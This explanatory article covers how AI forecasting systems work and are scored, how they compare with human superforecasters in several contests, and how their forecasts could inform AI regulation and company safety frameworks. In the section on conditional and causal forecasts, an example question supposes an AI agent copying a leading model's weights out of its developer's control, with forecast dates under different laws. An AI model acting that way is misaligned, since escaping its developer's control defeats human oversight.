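# AI-generated forecasts as inputs to AI regulation and AI company policy

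## What an AI-generated forecast is and how it could enter a decision about AI

An AI-generated forecast is a probability, or an estimate such as a date or a price, that a system built on large language models gives for something that has not happened yet. Such a system is called an AI forecaster, or bot. It automates judgmental forecasting, which means reading news, reports and statistics, then giving a numerical estimate for a question that no single data set can answer, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill by December. People have done this in scored tournaments for about fifteen years. Research led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that a small group of them, the superforecasters, consistently beat everyone else.

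The best AI forecasters now rival top human forecasters on general questions, and they answer in minutes. Regulators, government safety institutes and AI companies could use cheap forecasts of that quality because they often have to make decisions about a model before anyone knows what it can do or what harm it might cause. But a good record on elections and share prices does not show whether the same systems are accurate on questions about AI.

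In July 2026, for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander tested an AI forecasting system sold by FutureSearch. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections like the common cold, and Alexander asked the system how likely the US rate of such infections was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had opened 16 websites and started three subagents, which are additional model runs that each research part of the question. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7% and listed 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

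The reasons it gave amount to several conditions that would all have to be met. The project would have to succeed against more than 200 cold-causing viruses, where fifty years of vaccine work have failed. It would have to get through trials, approval and mass deployment by 2040 on less than $500 million. People would have to keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness, and somebody would have to measure the fall in colds in a country that does not routinely count them. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question. The agreement is mildly reassuring because it rules out a fluke of one program, but all three forecasters could draw on much the same public evidence, and nobody can score any of the forecasts until 2040.

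### Scoring a forecast

Builders therefore test their systems on questions that resolve soon, and they usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. They count each outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, square the gap between the probability and the outcome, and average the results over many questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if the event happens and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

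Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is the penalty for being wrong about the probability, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

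Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance occur. Calibration is easy to achieve and not very useful alone. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used FutureSearch's software to write 1,499 questions, of which about 29% resolved "yes". A forecaster who answered 29% every time would have had perfect calibration and a Brier score of about 0.21 (lower is better), but the forecasts would not have shown which events were more likely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on the same questions because it also distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

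### How an AI forecaster arrives at a number

Companies keep some details of their products private, but the published designs are similar. *LEAP* (2026), a paper on turning evidence into predictions, lists the usual components of recent systems: splitting up the question, searching for information, running several forecasts and correcting the result.

The first step is to split the question into smaller ones. On 500 of their questions, Bosse and colleagues had a model write three to five subquestions, research and forecast each, and pass the answers on to the final forecast. The Brier score fell from 0.141 to 0.132, and the split version scored better in 94% of random resamplings of the questions. All of the improvement was in calibration; the forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that did not. The research on the subquestions also ran two days later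 than the main research, so fresher news may explain some of the gain. For a question like the one about colds, splitting guards against the common mistake of judging an outcome plausible because each step toward it is plausible, when four independent steps with a 50% chance each have only about a 6% chance of all happening.

The system then searches for information. In the better designs, the model chooses each query after reading the results of the last one, as a person would. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured how much search improved the forecasts of a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On past questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, the Brier score improved from 0.123 without search to 0.114 with it. On 64 live prediction-market questions, where nothing about the outcome could leak in, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361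 without it, which is much worse than answering 50% every time.

Search also goes wrong in ways a careful person would catch. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders who had won prizes in a bot tournament. One bot forecast with near certainty that Google's share price would pass a given level because it found that the price had done so before. Another mistook an upcoming date in May for one in an earlier year. Several builders complained that their bots could not reach the best data because it was behind interactive dashboards or access restrictions.

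The system should extract a base rate from the evidence, meaning how often events of this kind have happened before. In the cold forecast, the base rate comes from the fifty years of failed vaccines, along with the observation that even lockdowns reduced the most common cold viruses only modestly. Metaculus, the platform that runs the tournament those builders entered, pooled eleven of its own analyses in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). Among prize-winners in autumn 2025, 40% of the top fifteen said they calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of the bottom half. One entrant quoted in *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* ranked base rates, combined with market and community predictions, well ahead of clever prompting.

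It is often unclear how the system gets from the base rate to its final number. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) say in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* that most AI forecasters collect evidence, discuss it in prose and then give a probability that isn't derived from any particular piece of it. The explanation of the 7% fits that description, because it gives four persuasive reasons but puts no number on any of them. Their alternative starts from a base probability, taken from a quantitative model where one exists, and converts it to odds. Each further piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by a stated factor. With a base of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. If one new fact doubles the odds and another multiplies them by 1.5, they become 3 to 9, which is 25%. The facts have to be independent of each other and not already reflected in the base probability, or the system counts the same evidence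 twice.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, this method scored 0.123 (lower is better), against 0.134 for the same model reasoning freely and 0.149 for the market's prices. With two smaller models on questions from another market, Kalshi, the market's prices scored better than the method. A regulator may benefit less from the accuracy than from being able to dispute a factor of two, which is much easier than disputing a paragraph.

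Single runs are erratic, so the system makes several. Alur and colleagues run ten agents that research the question separately. On ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, one run scored 0.118 and the plain average of ten scored 0.114. Having another model read all ten forecasts and judge between them was worse than averaging (0.117), because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They improved the score to 0.1125 with a supervisor that looked for points on which the agents disagreed, often a base rate, and ran new searches to settle them. Combining different models can help more than running one model repeatedly. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one that makes the same errors as the others.

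The last step is a statistical correction. Language models give forecasts that are too close to 50%, such as 60% where the evidence supports 85%. Platt scaling, the standard remedy, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant, which pushes every forecast away from 50%. With the constant that Alur and colleagues use, about 1.73, a 60% forecast becomes 67%. The correction improved their score from 0.114 to 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. The correction changes very low forecasts drastically, turning a raw 7% into 1.1%, and much less evidence supports its use there.

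Other builders do the opposite and keep their forecasts away from 0% and 100%, because one confident mistake can erase a season's gains. The technical documentation for FutureSearch's *Forecast* says that its yes-or-no forecasts never go below 3% or above 97%. (The limit cannot have applied to every version, because Alexander got a 1% from FutureSearch on a different question.) The company has also added a pass that makes related forecasts consistent with one another. FutureSearch (2026) reports that how far an agent's forecasts have to move in that pass predicts the agent's accuracy before any question resolves.

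Making a forecasting bot more complex often fails to improve it. One builder whom Dhawka and colleagues interviewed combined 54 predictions per question and was among the less competitive. Another, with one of the best bots, said that "complexity is unintuitively bad". More effort does seem to help up to a point. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that winners made about 28 model calls per question and non-winners 7, and that the top fifteen spent around $1.40 a question. The sales page for FutureSearch's *Forecast* lists prices of 9 to 20 cents by default and $1.20 at high effort. Alexander thinks a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

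### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

A plain forecast gives the probability that something happens, such as an AI agent copying a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of its developer's control before 2030. A conditional forecast gives the probability of that event if another event occurs first, such as Congress passing a law on incident reporting. A causal forecast estimates how much the law itself would change the probability, other things equal.

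People confuse conditional forecasts with causal ones without noticing, and the two can support opposite conclusions. Congress might pass the law because of a frightening near miss, in which case theft would be more likely in the worlds with the law even if the law helped prevent it. FutureSearch's software separates the two kinds of forecast. It makes conditional forecasts for events that nobody involved chooses, such as an election result, and uses a separate function for decisions. By default, that function is instructed to consider what the choice would cause and ignore what it would reveal.

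The weights question is one of the examples in FutureSearch's documentation. With no new law, the median date for the first such copying is August 2028. With mandatory incident reporting, a statutory investigator and real-time monitoring of the most advanced AI runs, it is October 2029. The documentation concludes that the law "buys about thirteen and a half months", but the forecasts don't support such a definite claim. The 10th to 90th percentile range is 2027 to 2033 in one case and 2027 to 2035 in the other, and nobody can score the difference between the two forecasts because only one of the two worlds will ever exist. Astral Codex Ten sees an advantage for AI forecasters here, because one can ask them the causal question directly, whereas traders in a prediction market exploit whatever the wording lets them. However, AI forecasters may not answer the question well.

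### Which decisions a forecast could change

Someone making a decision about AI would want to know when a capability will arrive, how likely an incident is, and what effects a policy would have.

Capability arrival matters because AI companies have tied some of their safety rules to what their models can do. A safety framework is a company's published policy on assessing and responding to severe risks. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has said it will require further safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI says it will not release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies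 with frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

Companies rely on capabilities partly for convenience. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that it is easier to evaluate what a model can do than how much risk it poses. But a test shows only what a model can do today, and better security against model theft can take longer to build than the next model takes to train. A company with a forecast that it would cross a threshold within six months could start on the security now. Without the forecast, it might finish a model that its own framework forbids it to release.

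A regulator could use an estimate of how likely an incident is to decide whether to delay a release. Estimates of policy effects could help a legislature decide whether to work on incident reporting or something else.

AI companies have already sought forecasts from people. Google DeepMind commissioned forecasters for its 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities in its Gemini models, and OpenAI had hired superforecasters before releasing GPT-4, as FutureSearch's chief executive Dan Schwarz recalls in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting supplied forecasts on five AI scenarios for a competition in writing four-page policy briefs. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes the briefs' intended reader as an official with 15 minutes to read and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

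### From a probability to an action

That official needs some way to turn a probability into a recommendation. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, *L* the loss if it happens, *s* the share of that loss which acting would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Acting costs *C* for certain, plus the part of the expected loss that remains, *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. Acting is cheaper when

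*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*L* × *s*).

Suppose delaying a model's release would cost $200 million and would prevent half of a $20 billion loss. The delay is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is above 2%, which is $200 million divided by $10 billion. At a probability of 1%, the delay saves $100 million on average, which is less than it costs. It saves $300 million at 3%, $1 billion at 10% and $3 billion at 30%. Learning that the risk is 30% rather than 10% would be alarming, but it should not change a regulator's decision, because the delay is worth its cost at either probability.

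The rule weighs a dollar lost in a catastrophe the same as any other dollar, so a cautious regulator may want to act at a lower probability than the rule's threshold. The rule also needs more than one forecast, because *s*, the share of the loss that the delay would prevent, is a causal estimate and difficult to make. If the delay would prevent a tenth of the loss instead of half, the threshold rises from 2% to 10%, and a 3% risk no longer justifies the delay.

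Brier scores are little help in judging whether a forecaster is good enough for a decision like this. By the formula above, forecasting 1% when the true probability is 3% adds 0.0004 to the expected score. Forecasting 10% when the true probability is 30% adds 0.04, a hundred times as much, although only the first error changes what the regulator does. A forecaster can therefore top a leaderboard because of its mid-range forecasts and still be unable to tell a 1% risk from a 3% one.

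The final correction can also change the decision here. If the agents' combined estimate of the risk is 7%, the uncorrected estimate supports the delay. Platt scaling with the constant of 1.73 lowers it to 1.1%, which makes the delay look like a waste of money. Forecasts from a system that never goes below 3% would support the delay whatever its agents found.

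## AI forecasters against human forecasters on general questions

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as top human forecasters. Most of the evidence comes from three public contests, and none shows a clear lead for either side. On the benchmark ForecastBench, several AI systems score about the same as a group of superforecasters. In the FutureEval tournaments, a team of professional forecasters finished slightly ahead of a team of bots. In September 2026, a bot won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time.

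The AI systems caught up quickly. The professionals beat the bots easily in the second quarter of 2025, and the superforecasters were well ahead on the harder half of ForecastBench as late as April 2026.

### ForecastBench

Each round of the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has 500 questions about events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, no model can have seen the answers in training. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

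The human score is based on the median forecasts of 39 superforecasters who answered one round of questions in July 2024. Today's AI systems have answered later rounds with different questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard the questions were. For a market question, the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the Brier score of the market's price on the day the forecasts were due. A score of zero means the forecaster was as accurate as the market, and a negative score means the forecaster was more accurate.

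*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis, reconstructed these scores from the benchmark's public data. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market had 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017. The leading system, from the British startup Cassi, has an adjusted score of −0.022. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates each question's difficulty from how well forecasters in general did on it. The overall ranking gives market and dataset questions equal weight.

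In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value doesn't establish that two forecasters are equally accurate, because it can also result from having too few questions to tell them apart. The institute says that the confidence intervals overlap a great deal and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

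AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions first, in May. By July, 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that counts only those questions. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this half of the benchmark may favor language models because it rewards looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. Cassi's system and one anonymous submission now also rank above the superforecaster median on market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events. No AI system had done that before.

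According to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, superforecasters had a comfortable lead on market questions only three months earlier. Both sets of scores below use the Brier Index, which converts a Brier score *B* to 100 × (1 − √*B*). Always answering 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

| Market questions, Brier Index (higher is better) | April 2026 | August 2026 |
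|---|---|---|
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Leading named AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The superforecasters appear to have become worse, although their forecasts date from 2024 and never changed. Dominus explains that the institute rescales everyone's score by the average difficulty of all the market questions, and newer questions were harder. Comparing each forecaster with the market in the same month is therefore safer. By that comparison, the superforecasters stayed three to four points ahead of the market, while the leading AI system really did improve, going from half a point behind the market to more than four points ahead within about four months.

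### The age and size of the human sample

Eight days after the parity announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with forecasts that people made once, two years earlier. Those people also worked largely alone and made few updates. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers, and Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

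The adjustment compares each side with the market of its own time, so superforecasters are not penalized for making their forecasts in 2024, without the news of 2026. But the method assumes that beating the market by a given margin was as hard in 2024 as it is now, and nobody has shown that. People also have much better AI research tools than they had in 2024, so a new panel might do better than the old one. The institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

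The small number of questions is a bigger problem. Only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions have resolved, and the 95% interval for their adjusted score runs from −0.035 to −0.002, so they may have beaten the market by a lot or by very little. Their average is therefore an imprecise benchmark for AI systems.

A commenter on an earlier announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, objected that comparing one AI system with the median of a crowd is unfair to the AI, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member. The objection is fair for the older results, which mostly came from single models, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines the forecasts of several models. Still, a system that matches the accuracy of the median forecast from 39 superforecasters is probably more accurate than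 most of them.

### FutureEval

The FutureEval tournaments avoid most of these problems, because people and bots answer the same new questions each season and the people can confer. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots competed on 297 questions between January and April 2026. Ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their records on the platform, answered a random sample of 99 of those questions. One question asked for the average US gasoline price in April, and another asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, which it was.

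Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It chose the ten bots for the team by their results on questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts and had the last hour and a half of the three days, which gave them slightly more recent news than any Pro who answered on the first day and did not update.

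The head-to-head score for each question is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team (the Pros) gave to what actually happened. The bots' average score in the spring was about −1.25, which is what they would get for giving 79% to an outcome to which the Pros gave 80%. Their average in the second quarter of 2025 was −20.03, about what they would get for giving that outcome 65%.

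| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the difference between the teams. The change from spring to summer is well within chance (p = 0.784), so it does not show that the bots improved. The spring tournament is still the better evidence that the gap is small, because the interval implied by the summer p-value is wider. Both seasons' results are compatible with a human lead of a few points, but not with a gap like the one in 2025.

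The two teams earned their points differently in the spring. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots led by 3.47 points on 21 numeric questions with continuous answers, but trailed by 2.51 points on the 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on the nine multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns against giving these differences much weight because the samples are small. The platform also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability on the plausible range, which prevents bots from submitting their worst errors. If the pattern is real, it is a slight drawback for regulators, who will often want a yes-or-no forecast of whether something will happen.

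Metaculus also ranked the Pros and bots individually and found that nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. Its table supports this for total scores, which reward answering more questions, but not for average scores. Both are based on peer scores, which compare a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 questions and averaged 23.2 points on them, a higher average than six of the ten Pros had. The 95% interval for that bot runs from 11 to 35, so it may have been lucky. GreeneiBot2, the bot with the highest total, answered all but five questions and averaged 20.5, almost exactly the same as the ninth Pro. Wilson reports that in the summer only four Pros had higher totals than every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places instead of nine.

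An official or company would usually buy one system, and one system does somewhat worse than a team. The bot that led on the qualifying questions scored −4.51 against the Pro team in spring, as if it had given a 76% chance to outcomes that the Pros gave 80%. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. The near-tie is therefore between ten Pros who could talk to each other and ten carefully selected bots, and it does not mean that any bot on the market is as good as a team of Pros.

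Ordinary chatbots forecast less accurately than specialized systems. Metaculus enters its own bots, which run a news search, put the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, forecast five times and combine the answers. One of these finished second among 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 the best of them was 18th of 173, because other builders had learned to get better forecasts from the same models through better research and checking. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written in November 2026 after conversations with the Forecasting Research Institute's staff, puts general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialized systems. On that estimate, the general models would match top humans by the end of the year.

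### The Metaculus Cup

Hundreds of people and bots entered the Metaculus Cup that ended on September 5, 2026, a forecasting tournament open to everyone. Its questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-center development, and how much Brent crude oil would cost. Bots finished first, second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data. It beat the entries of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

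The fifth-placed system appears to have been FutureSearch's, since the article mentions the fifth-placer's trading profits and then describes FutureSearch's. The article doesn't identify the runner-up. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) shows the standings on August 20, when a bot called laertes was first and the systems of two British startups, Cassi and Mantic, were fourth and fifth. Either startup could have moved up to second in the last two weeks.

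Published accounts of the summer Cup do not give the number of questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the spring Cup had about fifty, and that humans came first and second and a system from the startup Preseen came third. Fifty questions are too few to rank good forecasters reliably. In the spring FutureEval tournament, which had 99 questions, the best Pro's average had a margin of error of about plus or minus six points, enough to cover the gap between first place and ninth. With half as many questions, the margin would be about 40% wider. Liang's bot may therefore be no better than the one that came fifth. Three bots in the top five is better evidence of bots' skill than one bot in first place, and five were in the top ten in August, according to Telling the Future.

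The human opposition was also weaker than in the other two contests. Many people who enter the Cup answer only a few questions. In the spring, one of Metaculus's simple bots, running Claude 4.5 Sonnet, would have placed 33rd among all 1,130 people, but also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. The scoring rewards being close to the right answer for as long as possible, so it helps to revise a forecast whenever there is news, which a bot can do more easily than a person with a job. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

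When hundreds of systems compete, some will score well by chance, and this is a problem in all three contests. The best check is whether the same system does well in contests that use different questions. Besides leading ForecastBench, Cassi's system came sixth of 173 in the spring FutureEval bot tournament and was fourth in the Cup in late August. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* described it as the top-ranked AI on Metaculus's leaderboard. Luck could explain any one of these results but is unlikely to explain all of them.

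### Whether the forecasts improve on market prices

The most serious objection to ForecastBench is that forecasters see a market price before they answer a market question. The price is ten days old when forecasts are due, but it is still a very good forecast, so a system could score well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and complains that nobody has checked whether the top systems do the same. Regulators usually have to answer questions that have no market. If a system depends on prices, its ForecastBench score would be weak evidence of how well it would do on those questions.

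Plain language models do depend on market prices. The institute ran its own simple bots on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the bots' adjustments made their forecasts worse overall.

Dominus extended the comparison to the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. About 90 entries had scores that could plausibly reflect no difference from the market, and about two of those would be expected to appear significantly better by chance. Without the correction, two entries did appear significantly better. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.022 (95%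 interval −0.040 to −0.006, p = 0.004), and the superforecaster median had −0.017 (p = 0.017).

Dominus argues that these two p-values don't need the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters weeks before the analysis. This argument works for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, but it is weaker for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it topped the leaderboard, and that ranking was based on many of the same resolved questions as the p-value. Some of any luck that helped the system reach the top therefore also affects its p-value.

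In another respect the analysis is too harsh. It describes the 442 entries as losing to the price they were shown, but the adjusted scores behind that count use the market's price on the day the forecasts were due. That price is ten days fresher and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the one in the prompt. An entry that copied the older price exactly would have a slightly bad adjusted score, and with enough questions it would count as significantly worse than the market. When Dominus compares published scores with the older price, 204 of the 273 systems on the leaderboard, or 75%, do no better than copying it. That is still most of them. But Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did better than a price more recent than the one in their prompts. (A system with web access could have looked up the newer price for itself, and outside entrants don't publish what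 their systems see.)

The superforecasters also saw and used market prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Access to the price therefore doesn't make the comparison between people and AI systems unfair, but it does mean the comparison measures only how much each side can improve on a good forecast it already has. Cassi's system and the superforecasters seem to improve on it a little, and by about the same amount.

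Good Judgment prefers a different test, in which the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI was only as accurate as the market, and its written reasoning for one meeting included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters' probability of a cut was 100%, the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's was at one point below 90%. This is decent evidence that one system follows the market closely where a liquid market exists, but weak evidence that human forecasters are better. The Fed makes about eight rate decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen. The account of the superforecasters' performance comes from the company that sells their forecasts. A forecast of 100% also gets a perfect score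 if the event happens, but habitually forecasting 100% would eventually bring a heavy penalty under most scoring rules.

Trading profits are a more direct sign that a forecaster has information the market price doesn't reflect. FutureSearch has been betting on the prediction market Kalshi wherever its AI's forecast differs from the price, and the Hindustan Times reports a gain of 6% since June on an initial $100,000. That could easily be luck. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. This is much harder to attribute to luck, though it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and newspapers don't report on the people who tried something similar and lost their $35.

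### What the contests ask about

Nearly all the questions behind these results resolved within months. The spring FutureEval questions resolved between January and May 2026, and the Cup lasts about four months. ForecastBench also includes questions over longer periods, but Good Judgment noted in April that those resolved so far are mostly the short ones. A safety institute relying on these results to decide what to prepare for in 2028 would have to assume that accuracy over three months carries over to two years.

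People forecast less accurately the further ahead they look. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from events that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI forecasters, because good ones haven't existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgment is still better over several years, even though Mantic sells AI forecasts. A slightly longer test will begin in early 2027, when Metaculus hosts a contest on about 35 questions that resolve by the end of that year. Bots can win prizes in it, and Metaculus will post AI forecasts on every question, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026).

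Contest questions also need indisputable answers, so they tend to be about things that somebody already measures or reports. Good Judgment complains that even ForecastBench's market questions include ones like whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which anyone can settle from a climate database. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks on which there is little data. The company says it has not found language models that equal superforecasters in that work, but admits that its sample is small. It also cited Metaculus's finding that Pros led the bots "by a large margin" in every season. That was accurate in July but out of date by September, when Wilson (2026) published the spring results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The company's criticism of the questions is still sound. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a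 price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders consider them nearly settled before anyone forecasts. Dominus found that forecasters do best relative to the market on the uncertain questions, so a different mix could change the scores.

Contests of this size also can't show whether a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 3% one, the difference that decided the delayed release in the earlier example. Suppose every FutureEval question concerned an event with a true probability of 3%, and the Pros said 3% each time while the bots said 1%. The bots would lose about 1.3 points per question on average. That is roughly the gap between the teams in the spring, when the margin of error was 3.6 points either way, so a bot team could understate every such risk by a factor of three and still finish in a statistical tie.

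Astral Codex Ten considers the contest between AI and human forecasters more or less over for ordinary questions, but lists the kinds of question on which AI forecasters are still unproven. One is conditional forecasts. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Another is AI progress, which both top human forecasters and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated.

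## Forecasts of when AI capabilities will arrive

In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year, according to Astral Codex Ten. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. People solved one over the next 25 years. On September 8, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a second, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids move. The solution took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to Metz's *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of a third, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*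 (2026).

The same kinds of forecasters predict elections and oil prices about as well as anyone, so this error suggests that their skill may not carry over to questions about AI. Most of the detailed evidence on this comes from human forecasts, and it applies to AI forecasters only to the extent that they reason the same way.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it happens, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.95², or about 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible score. But some of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 5% will happen, and people mostly hear about those. If a forecaster gives 5% to each of twenty unrelated events, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so a critic looking for an embarrassing miss will usually find one even in the record of a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

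The question's exact wording also matters, and Astral Codex Ten doesn't give it. A similar question from the Forecasting Research Institute shows how much can depend on the details. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts from more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters, asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. A solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts it, which takes at least two years from publication.

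In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives a 2% chance for 2027, almost entirely because of the two-year rule. Mayland will probably be right, because the Navier–Stokes solution can't count before autumn 2028 and, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay institute has not decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann proof. But an official who took the 2% as the chance that AI would be able to solve such a problem by 2027 would have been badly misled, even if the forecast was accurate. For 2030, Mayland gave 40%, while the panel's experts had a median of 20.4% and its superforecasters 20.5%.

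A later human forecast is harder to excuse by pointing to the question's exact terms. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters interviewed by the institute gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. They already knew about the Navier–Stokes result. On October 6, OpenAI also proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians regarded as a step toward proving the full hypothesis.

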